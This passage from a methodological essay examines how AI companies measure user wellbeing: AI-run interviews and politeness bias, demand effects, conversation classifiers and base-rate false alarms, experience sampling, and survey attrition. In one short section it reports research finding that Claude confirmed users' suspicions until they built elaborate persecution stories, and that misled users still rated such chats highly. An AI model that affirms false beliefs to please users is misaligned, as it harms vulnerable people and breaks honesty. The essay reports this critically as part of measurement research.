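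Sympathy is harder to remove, since it helps make an interview bearable. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew they were talking to a machine and still rated it above the midpoint for politeness, clarity, impartiality and, by a smaller margin, compassion. Ratings above the midpoint were the study's preset criterion for success. These ratings suggest that people will tolerate an AI interviewer, but a compassionate listener can also lift someone's mood for a few minutes, which will affect their answer to a question about feelings at the end.

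An ordinary assistant may also remember earlier chats. A user who told it about a panic attack last week would find it hard to say today that all is well, which might make the answer more truthful. But memory also removes any sense of anonymity and makes the assistant feel more like an acquaintance. Heavy users have the longest shared history, so memory will affect their answers more than those of light users, creating a differential bias.

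Users may also worry about what the company will do with their answers. Under Anthropic's terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026, the company may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage, analyse one person's answers from several studies together and use them for improvements. Anthropic also says publicly that the interviews help shape how it builds Claude. Anthropic is right to disclose this, but knowing it gives people a reason to answer strategically. Someone who talks to Claude every night and fears new restrictions might play down how dependent they feel, while someone who wants a feature might exaggerate a complaint. The fear of restrictions is plausible, since about 12% of the people in Anthropic's large interview study worried that AI is too restricted.

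Finally, it is easier to ignore a machine. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, report an experiment that randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained person or a small language model. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. Students gave somewhat longer answers to the human interviewers, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Skipping may be a form of candour, since people who feel free to refuse have less need to invent an answer. But if the unhappiest people skip most, the average wellbeing score rises. The study supports the view that AI interviews are workable, but it can't show that the two methods are equivalent, because with about 20 people per group it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.9 standard deviations or more.

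Some of these problems can be detected in the transcripts. A company can give outside readers a random sample of follow-up questions and have them mark each as pursuing something good, something bad or neither. The readers should not know which company's assistant asked the questions. If users raised as many bad experiences as good ones but the interviewer followed up on the good ones twice as often, the interviewer is leading them. Politeness and fear can't be detected this way, because the transcript doesn't show what the person would have told someone else.

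### Claude asks Claude users about AI

Anthropic's 80,508 interviews are the largest case of an AI assistant asking people about AI. After a trial with 1,250 professionals, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. The interviews covered AI in general rather than Claude alone, which should slightly reduce the pressure to be polite.

At least one person did not separate the interviewer from the product. A respondent in South Korea had confided in Claude while a friendship was under strain, and had lost the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," the person told the interviewer. Treating the interviewer as the assistant under discussion could make people more polite, but this respondent criticised it bluntly. Anthropic counted an average of 2.3 distinct concerns per person, and only about 11% of people raised none. Politeness therefore did not silence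 people in general, although these figures can't show how many others held back.

The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. To learn about benefits, the interviewer asked, "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", and 81% of people said yes. One small step at any time is enough for a yes. To learn about concerns, the interviewer asked whether AI *could be developed* in ways that would go against people's vision or values, but not whether it had ever taken them further from what they wanted.

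The results show the same pattern. Among people who mentioned that AI helps them learn, 91% had experienced this, while among those who worried about losing mental skills, only 46% had seen it happen. Anthropic concludes that the benefits are mostly more grounded in experience and that the harms tend to be hypothetical. The questions alone could explain some of that gap, but not all of it, because 79% of those who complained that AI's unreliability leads to bad decisions had experienced the problem first-hand.

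Asking for hopes first may also have made people dwell on tensions between their hopes and fears, and Anthropic's defence of the interview addresses this possibility. Across five topics, people who mentioned a benefit were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely as others to mention the matching harm. Anthropic argues that an effect of the interview's structure should have been about equal for every topic. This is a fair point, although a question might lead people more on one topic than on another. The argument does not address whether answers were too positive overall. If every respondent had been slightly too kind about AI, the 81% would be too high, and so would the 67% whom Claude classified as having a positive attitude to AI, regardless of the differences between topics.

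The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. People in lower- and middle-income countries were more positive about AI, and Anthropic offers several plausible reasons, such as less exposure to AI at work. Another plausible reason is that norms about criticising someone to their face differ between countries.

The interviewer could have asked a random half of the people about concerns first, to test whether question order affected the answers. With a sample of this size, that experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an order effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Instead, the interviewer asked everyone the hopeful question first, so more interviews of the same kind could not have shown what difference the order made.

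### Demand effects and how to bound them

A demand effect is a change in people's answers caused by what they think the researchers expect or want. It can happen even when people have no fondness for the questioner. Someone filling in a university's web form may guess that the researchers hope to find harm from AI, and adjust their answers to fit. Randomised trials can also have demand effects, although the purpose is harder to guess when the comparison group also gives up the assistant for a day, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

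Researchers usually try to hide a study's purpose or ask people afterwards what they thought it was. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead proposed telling one random group that the researchers hope for higher answers and another that they hope for lower ones. The two groups' averages mark the range within which demand could have moved the answer. Across 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that ordinary demand effects are modest.

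Suppose a company applies this to life satisfaction. Among users of its assistant, the average is 7.0 for people who hear that it hopes for lower answers and 7.6 for people who hear that it hopes for higher ones. In a comparison group of non-users, the averages are 6.9 and 7.3. The worst case for the assistant is that demand had pushed users' answers up and non-users' answers down, and the best case is the reverse:

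smallest effect = 7.0 − 7.3 = −0.3

largest effect = 7.6 − 6.9 = +0.7

The true difference between the groups lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so the survey doesn't show whether it is positive. If the company could show that both groups had felt the same pressure, it could compare the two low figures with each other and the two high figures with each other, and the range would shrink to between 7.0 − 6.9 = 0.1 and 7.6 − 7.3 = 0.3. But the hints moved users' answers by 0.6 and non-users' by only 0.4, which suggests that users are more eager to oblige. Sampling error widens all these ranges.

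The method assumes that an explicit hint shifts people's answers at least as much as the study's own cues do. It would fail if many people did the opposite of what the hint suggested, or if the ordinary cues were stronger than the hint. The second failure is plausible here because the figure of 0.13 comes from tasks set by strangers, and a request from an assistant that people have talked to every day for a year could influence them more. Politeness also differs from demand in that a person can be kind to an assistant without guessing what its maker wants to find, and the hints would not detect that kindness. Because the hints distort answers, a company should give them only to a separate random part of the sample and take its main result from everyone else.

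### A test with three askers

The design that Nass and colleagues used on 30 people would work for an assistant with little change. A company, or anyone else who can recruit its users, takes one set of questions and randomly assigns each person to answer them in one of three places:

- in a chat with the assistant that the person normally uses
- in a chat with a different assistant
- on a plain web form that carries no company's branding

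The wording, order and answer scales must be identical, and the assistants must not comment on answers or ask follow-up questions. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of who is asking from the effect of what they ask. Everyone should also see the same statement about who will read the answers, because a form that seems anonymous would differ from the chats in more than one way. The questions should cover both kinds of candour. They could include the standard life satisfaction question, the three-item loneliness scale and a question about whether the person's usual assistant has made life better or worse.

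If people rate their usual assistant more highly when it asks than when the other assistant or the form does, they are being polite or loyal to it in particular. If ratings are higher when either assistant asks than on the form, people are probably being polite to chatbots in general. If people report more loneliness to both assistants than on the form, they may be more candid with a chatbot, or the chat may have brought their loneliness to mind. Comparing averages can't show which explanation is right, because answers on the form may also be inaccurate. It helps to add a question whose answer can be checked, such as how many days the person used the assistant last week. With the person's consent, the company can compare the reply with its logs and see which method gets the most accurate answers about use.

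To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of the groups, the test needs about 390 people in each. If the researchers compare all three pairs and correct for the extra tests, they need about 520 per group. A university could afford that, but the sample may still be too small. If answers vary as much as they did in the Ash study, 0.2 standard deviations is 0.55 points of life satisfaction, so the test could miss a bias as large as the effect the company hopes to report. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group.

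The most important number is often the difference in bias between heavy and light users. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 785 heavy and 785 light users per asker, or around 4,700 people for three askers. That is about 6% of the number of people Anthropic's interviewer talked to in a week.

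## Inferring wellbeing from conversations and usage logs

A company that uses conversation classifiers doesn't ask users any questions, so it avoids the problem of people giving polite answers. But people usually write to an assistant to get something done rather than to describe how their lives are going, so the company has to infer their wellbeing and then show that the inference is right.

### From a chat to a percentage

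Anthropic's study of emotional conversations with Claude is a good example of the usual procedure because its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) sets out each step.

The first step is to define a label, because all later results depend on it. Anthropic called a conversation affective if someone turned to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need, for coaching, counselling, companionship, relationship advice, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Claude separately judged which of about 116,000 chats were emotionally significant to the user, and 14% of the significant chats fell outside the affective categories. These often involved medical information, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. A question from someone frightened about a lump could therefore go uncounted, though it may matter more to their wellbeing than an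 hour of career coaching.

Next, the company builds the classifier. It can train one on thousands of labelled examples, but writing instructions for a general language model is quicker. Anthropic gave a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, each transcript and the category definitions in random order, and told it to choose every category that applied.

The company then compared Claude's labels with those of human readers. Three people labelled 11 conversations, settled their differences and went on to label 100 independently. Claude agreed with them about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. The chats in this check came from people who had sent feedback or reported bugs, who may not write like other users. Percentage agreement also makes a classifier look better than it is when the label is rare. If 3 chats in 100 are affective, a classifier that never applies the label will still agree with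 the readers on 97.

Finally, the company runs the classifier on a large sample and publishes totals. Out of about 4.5 million chats from April 2025, Anthropic counted 131,484 (2.9%) as affective and less than 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. Anthropic's staff saw summaries of groups of chats, not the chats themselves, which protects privacy but makes individual mistakes harder to notice.

Anthropic's 2.9% figure is the share of chats that were affective, not the share of users who had one. If one in 35 of each user's chats were affective, the figure would be 2.9% even though every user had such chats. Anthropic did not follow individual users, so we can't tell from this figure how many people have an affective chat over a month or a year.

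### Chats compared with survey answers

OpenAI's analysis did follow individuals. Phang and colleagues compared a random group of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud, with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The researchers ran the classifiers on transcripts of the voice chats and kept only the labels.

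The power users set off every classifier more often, but the averages hid large differences among them. Among about 6,000 power users who chatted mainly in English, most rarely or never set off a given classifier, while a few in the top tenth set it off in more than half of their conversations. A company that reports only a platform-wide average would miss these people.

The researchers also checked the labels against the linked survey, for the roughly 400 respondents who chatted mainly in English. Respondents who called ChatGPT a friend had more chats in which they expressed affection, sought support or treated it as human. This is useful evidence that the labels reflect how people regard ChatGPT. But the survey was mostly about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so the researchers could not use it to check whether the labels reflect how people's lives are going.

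The randomised trial that OpenAI ran with MIT came closer, because participants completed established scales. People who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their chats. There was no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, even though two of the five broad classifiers were meant to detect them. Validating a company's loneliness label therefore does not also validate its dependence label.

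### Why a brighter last message is not a better life

Anthropic also looked at how people's tone changed during coaching, counselling, companionship and advice conversations. For conversations with at least six messages from the user, it had Claude rate the tone of the user's first three and last three messages on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began, though the most common result was no change. Anthropic took this to suggest that Claude "doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns".

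The usual course of a conversation could produce the same result. As Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, people may describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral language later. They also tend to thank a model in their last message, and "thanks, that helps" sounds cheerful whatever happens afterwards. The sample also excludes anyone who gives up in annoyance after four messages. Running the same analysis on chats about spreadsheets could test this explanation. If tone improves just as much in those chats, the improvement has little to do with emotional support.

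The rating is also a poor guide to wellbeing. Claude was instructed to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, and the instructions included "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. This measures tone consistently, but anyone concerned about the writer would want that message labelled negative. On a standard set of tweets, the classifier chose correctly between positive, negative and neutral 67.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best known system.

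Even a perfect measure of tone would cover only the time someone spent chatting. A person could leave every chat relieved and still grow lonelier over a year, perhaps because the relief made it easier not to call a friend. Anthropic says that it can't claim lasting benefits and has not studied dependence. Its finding is fair evidence that emotional chats don't typically become more negative as they go on, but the analysis treated each chat separately, so it would miss a decline over weeks.

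### Chats that could disempower people

Anthropic's disempowerment study used more detailed labels. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk:

- Reality distortion: the assistant could lead someone to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
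- Value judgment distortion: someone leaves moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: someone hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

Claude rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers call these ratings "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do. Claude also rated four circumstances that might increase the danger: whether the person treated the AI as an authority, was attached to it, depended on it, or was vulnerable, such as being in a crisis.

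Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe risks, at 0.076% of chats, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 chats. Around 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of chats about software. Signs that a risk had become real were much rarer. About 0.048% of chats had signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% had signs that someone had acted against their values, such as regret over a message they had sent. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as minimums, since people who regret something may never come back to tell Claude.

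More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human reader's. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because with four levels, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. The label for treating the AI as an authority was also applied to many users who did the reverse. The second most common pattern among the flagged chats that the researchers sorted by role was users telling Claude to call them "Master".

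To see how users felt about such chats, the researchers analysed over 500,000 chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average for chats with each of the three risks, and for those where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where there were signs that users regretted their actions. People can mark down an outcome they recognise as bad, but someone who has been misled doesn't know it, so approval is least reliable where the harm is hardest to notice. The comparison is limited because people who leave ratings are unusual and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

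### Three figures for companionship

A study of Character.AI shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the app, 237 of whom also donated chats, and measured companionship in three ways.

| Evidence | What counted as companionship | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
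| Multiple-choice question about main use | Choosing the social or relational option | 11.8% |
| Description of the relationship in a few keywords | Any companionship term, even alongside others | 51.0% |
| Donated chats | At least one conversation that the classifier labelled as companionship | 92.9% |

The lowest figure leaves out everyone for whom companionship is a secondary reason, and perhaps some who were embarrassed to choose it. The middle figure may be too high because of the question's wording. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the question offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, and two of those four words suggest companionship.

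The highest figure depends on a very low bar. Donors gave about 20 sessions each, and a single one was enough. If a classifier wrongly labelled 5% of sessions, then

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so 64% of people who had never sought companionship would still be counted. Errors probably explain only a small part of the 92.9%, though, because a separate analysis of topics found emotional support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic roleplay in 68.0%. Fiction is a bigger problem. Character.AI users often write as invented characters, and it is hard for a classifier to distinguish a lonely user from a user who is playing a lonely prince.

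The paper is also inconsistent. It reports that 47.8% of people who did not name companionship as their main use had at least one such chat. If donors named it about as often as everyone else, the share of all donors with such a chat could be at most about 54%, so the two figures can't both describe the same donors in the same way.

The 11.8% figure is the best estimate of how many people use the app mainly for company, because only users know why they use it. The share who get some companionship from it is probably closer to half. The 92.9% is best read as the share of donors who had ever had at least one conversation that resembled companionship.

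All three measures were associated with lower wellbeing, so the direction of the association did not depend on which one was used. But the data came from a single point in time, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore overstates what the data can show.

The people who donated chats also differed from those who did not. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, each extra unit of wellbeing was associated with about 17% lower odds of donating, and each extra unit of willingness to confide in chatbots with about 46% higher odds. Donated chats are therefore likely to make users look more troubled than they are. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such a correction depends on assumptions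 about people's unmeasured reasons that the data can't confirm. Donors could also choose which conversations to share and remove sensitive passages, which may have made them look less troubled.

### What hours of use can show

Usage logs don't need a classifier, but heavy use is as ambiguous as return visits. Longer use went with more loneliness in the ChatGPT trial, while more days of use went with higher life satisfaction among Ash users. On one app, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but at the same intensity, those who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing. Their measure of intensity came from a questionnaire that included pride in using chatbots, so it isn't equivalent to logged hours. Even so, a company that treated hours as a sign of either harm or benefit would be wrong about many of its users. The time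 of use is also ambiguous, since someone online at 3 a.m. may have insomnia, a night shift or a new baby.

### False alarms when a state is rare

The most serious states are also the rarest. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have chats with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gives the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

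Suppose that 0.15% of users really are in some state, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of people in the state) and a specificity of 99% (it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else). Both figures are invented, and they are generous. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | In the state | Not in the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
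| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

Nearly nine in ten flagged people are not in the state, because the 1% of unaffected people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of affected people who are correctly flagged. For half of the flags to be right, specificity would have to be nearly 99.87%. False alarms may be acceptable if the only consequence is that someone sees a helpline number, but they make the raw count of flags far too high to use as an estimate of how many people are in the state. Here, 1.13% of users are flagged, more than seven times the true share.

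If the company knows how accurate its classifier is, it can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives back 0.15%. But if specificity were 98.9%, the same number of flags would imply a true share of 0.04%, and if it were 99.1%, they would imply 0.26%. To estimate specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would need to check about 38,000 people who are not in the state, but validation sets of around 100 chats are common. OpenAI makes the same comparison with testing for a rare disease, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

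Like long conversations, people with many chats are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of chats and its errors are independent. Each week, a person with 5 chats has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, and a person with 50 has about a 39% chance. If the company counts anyone with a flagged chat, it will wrongly count a much larger share of heavy users than of light users.

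### What a transcript leaves out

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but some of what matters is not in the text, because people tell an assistant about only part of their lives. About 40% of the chats that Sharma and colleagues sampled were about software, and a programmer who asks only about code could be grieving or newly in love without the chats showing it. Other people write about their feelings only when something is wrong, so their chats contain no evidence of the times when they are doing well.

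The assistant's replies can also shape what people write. Less than 0.1% of Claude chats contained romantic or sexual roleplay, which Anthropic attributes partly to training Claude to discourage it, so the figure depends on the model as well as its users. In some of the chats that Sharma and colleagues describe, people moved from vague suspicions to elaborate stories of persecution as Claude confirmed each claim. However, in the OpenAI and MIT trial, a voice with a more engaging personality expressed more emotion, but its users did not clearly do the same. A company that changes its model during a study should still check whether the labels mean the same thing before and after.

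This makes trends hard to interpret. In the rated Claude chats, signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about it, or whether the group of users had changed. They also suggest that users may have complained less about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, leaving personal chats as a larger share of the total.

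Human raters can't establish how a user felt, because they read the same transcript as the classifier. If someone writes "I'm fine, just tired", two readers and a classifier may all label the message neutral and be wrong about the writer's state of mind. Zhang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with their model's labels for chats 93% of the time, which is good evidence that the model labelled the chats as people would, but not evidence of how the writers felt. Even experts differ when judgement is needed. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, even though they were judging the model's replies, which they could see in full, rather than a user's state of mind.

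### Checking labels against how people feel

A proper check needs a measure of wellbeing that does not come from the chats. With their consent, a random sample of users would complete an established questionnaire, such as the three-item loneliness scale, on a plain form and at a time unrelated to their use of the assistant. The sample has to include people who never discuss anything personal, because a classifier is most likely to miss them. The company should finalize the classifier before anyone sees the answers. Otherwise, it could keep adjusting the classifier's instructions until the results match the questionnaire.

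The results should include sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that are correct, separately for heavy and light users, each language and each version of the assistant. They should also show whether the classifier predicts loneliness better than age and hours of use do, since otherwise there is little reason to read anyone's chats. Before using the labels to track change, the company has to survey the same people again and check whether those whose labels changed also feel different.

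For a common state this is affordable. If 20% of users are lonely, a sample of 500 will contain about 100 lonely people, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of around 70% to within 9 percentage points. For a state that affects 0.15% of users, a sample of about 23,000 would contain only about 35 cases. A short questionnaire is also not enough to identify suicidal intent, so clinicians would have to interview people and be ready to help them. The company could save money by interviewing mainly people the classifier has flagged, which would show how many flags are correct. But it would learn almost nothing about the people the classifier misses, because they make up only about 1 in 6,600 of the unflagged users in the example above.

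## Choosing the moments and the people to ask

Researchers need answers from people at times unrelated to their use of the assistant, whether they are checking a classifier properly or surveying users' wellbeing. For a survey, they also need answers from people who have stopped using the assistant. Both kinds of answer are hard to get for a company that reaches people only through its product.

### Asking people in the moment

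In experience sampling, researchers ask people several times a day or week how they feel at that moment. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) dates the method to the early 1970s. Early participants usually filled in paper forms when they heard a signal. Researchers still call the prompts "beeps", although most now come from a phone app.

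The main advantage of asking people how they feel in the moment is that they don't have to remember it later. When people summarise a period, they give extra weight to its most intense moment and to how it ended, and Stone and colleagues cite evidence of this in people's recall of a single day. People also tend to remember more emotion than they reported at the time, and *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* describes the gap as typically larger for negative feelings. However, *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* lists studies that found the gap only for positive feelings, only for negative ones, or not at all.

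People often reconstruct past feelings from how they see the events now. This source of recall error matters especially for an assistant. If it has just helped someone take a kinder view of a quarrel, that person may remember a better week than they had.

However, it is sometimes better to measure what people remember. Stone and colleagues note that people's overall memory of pain predicts some of their later behaviour better than the average of their momentary ratings does. A company that wants to know how people's days go should ask in the moment, but a remembered summary may be more useful for predicting what they will do next.

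People also need instructions. In a small experiment that Stone and colleagues describe, 68% of people with minimal training said they had rated the moment just before the call, as the researchers had asked, compared with 98% of those with fuller training.

### Random prompts and prompts tied to an event

A prompt can arrive at a random time or follow a particular event. *Ecological Momentary Assessment in Behavioral Research* describes a study that used both. Participants started an entry themselves whenever they felt a strong temptation to overeat, and their phones also signalled at random times to get a representative sample of their moods. Random prompts alone would have missed many of the temptations, and entries about temptation alone would have exaggerated how much of the day people spent struggling with food.

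Opening an assistant is also an event, so questions at the end of a chat have the same weakness as the entries about temptation.

*Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* (Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of prompt among 626 adults in four European countries. Each person received seven prompts a day at random times, plus others when a wristband detected that they had been sitting, walking or running for a set time. People answered 63.4% of all prompts. Their odds of answering were 21% lower for random prompts than for those triggered by the wristband, and 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays. Random prompts are harder to answer because they also arrive at inconvenient moments, but a study needs them to cover those moments.

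### How many prompts people answer

Bouchan and colleagues cite an average response rate of 79% across 477 articles on all kinds of subjects. For wellbeing, *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Parental Well-Being and Time Use* cites a review by De Vries and Bartels that found an average of 72% and a range from 43% to 95%. Five two-minute prompts a day for two weeks take each participant 140 minutes, and some will interrupt a meeting or a meal.

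Response rates can also fall during a study. In Howard and Lamb (2023), *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, the response rate among 196 students fell from 88.9% to 70%. Students who answered less often did not differ in mental health from those who answered more, but the moments students missed may still have differed from the moments they reported.

### Whether repeated asking changes the answers

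Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, review evidence that people report more negative feelings at the start of a study than later, with no apparent change in their lives. The effect was small to medium in four studies, though some other evidence conflicts with it. A company that starts prompting people on the day they sign up could mistake this decline in reported negative feelings for a benefit of its assistant.

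People can also answer more carelessly as prompts accumulate. In one study in the same review, the share of suspiciously fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in a week. People get quicker with practice, though, so speed alone doesn't prove carelessness.

It is less clear whether the questions change the feelings themselves. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* found no upward or downward trend in mood or suicidal thoughts as people answered more prompts, but only 55 people completed the questionnaires before and after, so a small change could have gone unnoticed. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* describes mixed earlier results. In one, by Conner and Reid, people reported their happiness for 14 days, and those prone to negative feelings became less happy while the others became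 happier. If that holds more widely, repeated questions could bias a comparison between an assistant's users and other people, because the users may be more prone to negative feelings.

Asking less often may not prevent such effects. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people became clearer about their emotions during the study regardless of how many prompts they received each day. It is safer to discard the first day or two, as Bouchan and colleagues did, and to send a comparison group the same questions on the same schedule. Any effect of the questions that is equal in both groups cancels out when the groups are compared.

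### Why an assistant samples the wrong moments

Suppose that a person's mood is 4 out of 10 in stressful hours, which make up 30% of their waking time, and 7 in the rest. The true average is

0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 7 = 6.1

The assistant asks about mood whenever the person opens it, which they do in 60% of stressful hours and 20% of other hours. The average of their answers is

(0.30 × 0.60 × 4 + 0.70 × 0.20 × 7) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 1.70 / 0.32 ≈ 5.3

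Stressful hours make up 30% of the person's life but account for 56% of the answers, so the average is 0.8 too low even though every answer is honest and the question is valid.

Then their employer starts using the assistant for routine work, and the person opens it equally often in both kinds of hour. The measured average rises to 6.1, although their mood has not changed. The company's chart shows an improvement of 0.8 points, and it will show the same improvement for thousands of users if their habits change in the same way.

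In general, the error depends on how closely opening the assistant goes with mood:

measured average − true average = covariance of mood and chance of opening / average chance of opening

The covariance is positive if people open the assistant more when they feel good, and negative if they open it more when they feel bad. Here it is −0.252, and dividing by 0.32 gives an error of −0.79. If people opened an assistant mostly for fun, the error would be positive, and its users would look happier than they are. Sending more questions within the app does not reduce the error, because the number of questions isn't in the formula.

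The same mechanism can distort a comparison between heavy and light users. Suppose two people have identical lives and the moods above. The heavy user opens the assistant in 90% of stressful hours and 80% of other hours, while the light user opens it in 30% and 5%.

| | Heavy user | Light user |
|---|---|---|
| True average mood | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Share of answers from stressful hours | 33% | 72% |
| Measured average mood | 6.0 | 4.8 |

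The heavy user appears 1.2 points happier only because someone who has the assistant open nearly all day reports on nearly the whole day.

### Getting a fair sample of moments

The first remedy is to send prompts at random times from a separate app. If the assistant's own app sends them, each prompt also reminds people to use the assistant, and the prompts stop when someone deletes the app. A separate app also removes some of the pressure to be polite.

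Random prompts still depend on people answering. Suppose the person above answers 60% of prompts in stressful hours and 85% in others. The overall response rate is 77.5%, close to the usual average, and the measured mood is

(0.30 × 0.60 × 4 + 0.70 × 0.85 × 7) / 0.775 ≈ 6.3

The error has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.2 and changed direction, because the survey now misses stressful hours instead of including too many of them. A decent response rate therefore doesn't rule out bias.

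A study should record which prompts people miss. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) used phone sensors to record where 592 people in Germany were and what they were doing, even when they didn't answer a prompt. Their models used over 400 pieces of information to predict which of more than 25,000 prompts people would answer. People's past response rate was the most useful predictor, followed by their surroundings, such as whether they were at home or at work. A simpler method is to ask people, as researchers did in *In the moment, out of reach*. Each morning, they asked adolescents which of the previous day's prompts they had missed and why. Sleep explained many of the missed early prompts, and school explained many of the late-morning ones.

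What an analyst can do about missed prompts depends on the reason:

- If the app crashes at random, the study loses precision but the average stays unbiased.
- If people miss prompts at work and the phone records where they are, the analyst can give the answers from work more weight. If the stressful hours in the example were simply working hours, this would bring the average back to 6.1.
- If people ignore prompts because they feel miserable, nothing in the record reveals it, and any correction depends on a guess about how they felt.

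Finally, it helps to compare each person's ratings with their own at other times, since someone who marks everything high will do so in every hour. But a company shouldn't simply compare hours with the assistant to hours without it. Even with a perfect random sample of the person's day, mood would average 5.3 in the hours when they opened the assistant and 6.5 in the hours when they didn't, because they open it more often in stressful hours and not because it affects their mood. The fair comparison is between stressful hours with and without the assistant, where mood is 4 in both, so each prompt should also ask what the person is doing and how stressful it is. This comparison still misses part of the benefit if the assistant makes some hours less stressful.

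### Who is missing from a survey of users

A survey can miss people because it cannot reach them, because they decline to take part, or because they drop out later. Statisticians call these problems coverage, self-selection and attrition.

A survey of the assistant's users leaves out people who have never used it. These people could serve as a comparison group, though they may differ from users in many other ways. Anthropic tried to reach them with its Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 Americans recruited through the polling company YouGov and weighted to represent the country. That survey covers attitudes to AI, but a company could recruit people for a wellbeing survey in the same way.

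Minors are also missing from many results. Claude is open only to people aged 18 and over, so Anthropic describes its findings on emotional conversations as patterns among adults. We can't tell from findings about adults how teenagers who use AI companions are doing, yet *Living with AI Companions* cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used one.

Former users are easy to overlook because a survey inside the product never reaches them. A study's entry rules can exclude them too. *Living with AI Companions* was open only to people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters, which excluded anyone who disliked it and left within two weeks.

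Some people also see an invitation and ignore it, so a study includes only those who choose to take part. The people who joined Anthropic's large interview study, for example, chose to spend time talking to an AI about AI. The most engaged people are also the most likely to finish. In a survey of chatbot users recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 81.4% of those who completed every section used AI daily, compared with 28.7% of those who completed only part of the survey.

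Very distressed people may be missing for a different reason, since depression can leave someone without the energy to fill in a form. But an assistant's survey could instead reach too many of them if people open the assistant mostly when something is wrong. A company therefore can't assume it knows whether its survey overstates or understates users' wellbeing.

### How a falling average can look stable

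Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users, and 800 rate their lives at 7.5 while 200 rate theirs at 5.0, so the average is 7.0. Over the next six months everyone's rating falls by half a point, and the true average drops to 6.5. If the 200 unhappier people quit and no longer get the survey, only the other 800 respond. They now answer 7.0, so the survey average is the same as before.

Comparing each person's scores over time would reveal this, because the 800 who stayed all fell from 7.5 to 7.0. But this comparison fails if people leave because they have got worse. Suppose all 1,000 start at 7.0, 200 of them fall to 4.5 and quit, and the rest don't change. The true average is again 6.5, but the company measures 7.0 and finds no decline in anyone still answering.

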